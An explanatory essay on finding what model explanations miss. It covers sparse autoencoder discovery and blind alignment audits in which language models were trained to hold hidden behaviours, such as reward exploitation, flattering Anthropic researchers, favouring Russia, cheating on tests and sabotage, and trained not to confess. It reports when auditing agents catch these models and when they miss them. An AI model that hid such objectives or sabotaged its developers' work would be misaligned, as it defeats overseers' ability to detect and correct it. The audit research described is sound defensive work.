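Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that feature dictionaries are better at discovering concepts than at detecting concepts chosen in advance. They cite an evaluation by Kantamneni and co-authors on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that read dictionary features did no better than those that read the network's activity directly. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the dictionary's version of the activity contains less information than the original.

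Each of those tasks began with a named concept. For discovery, the concept is the result of the search. Movva and co-authors, for example, wanted to know what makes people engage with news headlines:

1. They trained a dictionary on a language model's numerical representations of the headlines.
2. They selected the dictionary features that best predicted engagement.
3. They had a language model label those features, and treated each label as a hypothesis.

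This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or simply prompting a language model, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. A similar search examined data on which chatbot replies people prefer, the kind of data developers use for training. People often chose toxic replies over the alternatives and often rejected replies that emphasised environmental sustainability.

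Both examples are about patterns in human judgements, but the target could also be a network's decisions or an explanation's errors about those decisions. Once the search has produced a label, researchers can annotate the data for that concept directly, without the dictionary, and check whether the pattern holds. An unreliable feature does less harm here than in detection because this check can expose it. The check is necessary because a search through 10,000 irrelevant features with a 5% significance threshold would select about 500 by chance. Even a successful check establishes only a correlation, so a claim about a network still needs an intervention.

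Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have picked it in advance, even if it is familiar. A hospital tag would qualify. Patterns too faint for people to see are much harder, because nobody could write an accurate label from examples. A feature in the dictionary's residual wouldn't appear in the search at all.

### Blind audits of language models

In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and another group tries to discover it. These audits test the investigation rather than a particular explanation, but they measure how often a search succeeds when there is something to find.

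Sheshadri and colleagues describe an early audit by Marks and co-authors (2025) of a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how training rewarded it. Three of four human teams discovered the objective. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent investigated the same model using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

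To get results from more than one model, Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.3 one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which made 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses, and any correct guess counted as a success.

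| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing replies with a chosen opening, with many automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

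The three best tools didn't require access to the network's internals. Feature dictionaries gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. The agent discovered that one model was sceptical of AI regulation in one of 16 attempts without a dictionary and in eight of 16 with one. The evidence could still be hard to interpret, as it was with heat maps. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the dictionary showed features about competitive programming problems, but the agents didn't work out what the model was doing.

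The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, it averaged 51.3% for the easiest type, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even these models may be too easy a test, because narrow training on one behaviour leaves traces that behaviour learned in ordinary training might not.

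In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

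The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had correctly flagged individual conversations in which the other two committed sabotage or even stated their intention to, but this evidence was lost when the software averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. He also knew he was looking for sabotage, so his task was closer to confirming a suspicion than the task in *AuditBench* was.

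### Checking an explanation for omissions

These results suggest an order of work for someone who has an explanation and wants to know what it leaves out:

1. Write down the explanation's claim, the inputs it covers and the features it names. Change each named feature and check that the output responds as claimed.
2. Test the model on data from a new source, such as another hospital. A sharp fall in accuracy suggests an unnamed feature, though it doesn't identify one.
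3. Sort inputs by the explanation's error and compare the worst errors in each direction.
4. Group attributions across the whole dataset and look at every group, including the small ones. If there is a model trained on different data, compare its attributions for the same inputs.
5. Search a feature dictionary, if one exists, for features that predict the explanation's errors. For a language model, also run many varied conversations and read the strangest ones individually.
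6. Describe each candidate in words, then add it to some inputs and remove it from others. Make random changes of the same size as a control, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the X-ray markers.
7. Plant a feature in a copy of the model, confirm that the copy relies on it, and have someone who doesn't know what it is repeat the search. Do this with several kinds of feature and record how often the search succeeds.

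The last step takes the most work and is the easiest to skip, but without it nobody can tell how strongly a failed search suggests that there is nothing to find. Suppose there is a 30% chance before the search that the model relies on a harmful unnamed feature, and that the search produces no false positives. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the easiest models. If a search with that success rate finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. With the 22.2% average success rate for the hardest models, it falls only to 25%.

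Those success rates also apply only to features like the planted ones. If a search finds planted tags 90% of the time and planted blur 10% of the time, finding nothing is good evidence that the classifier doesn't use another tag, but almost no evidence that it doesn't use another blur. A hospital with this result can reasonably conclude that the classifier probably doesn't depend on a visible mark in the image, but not that it depends only on the lesion.
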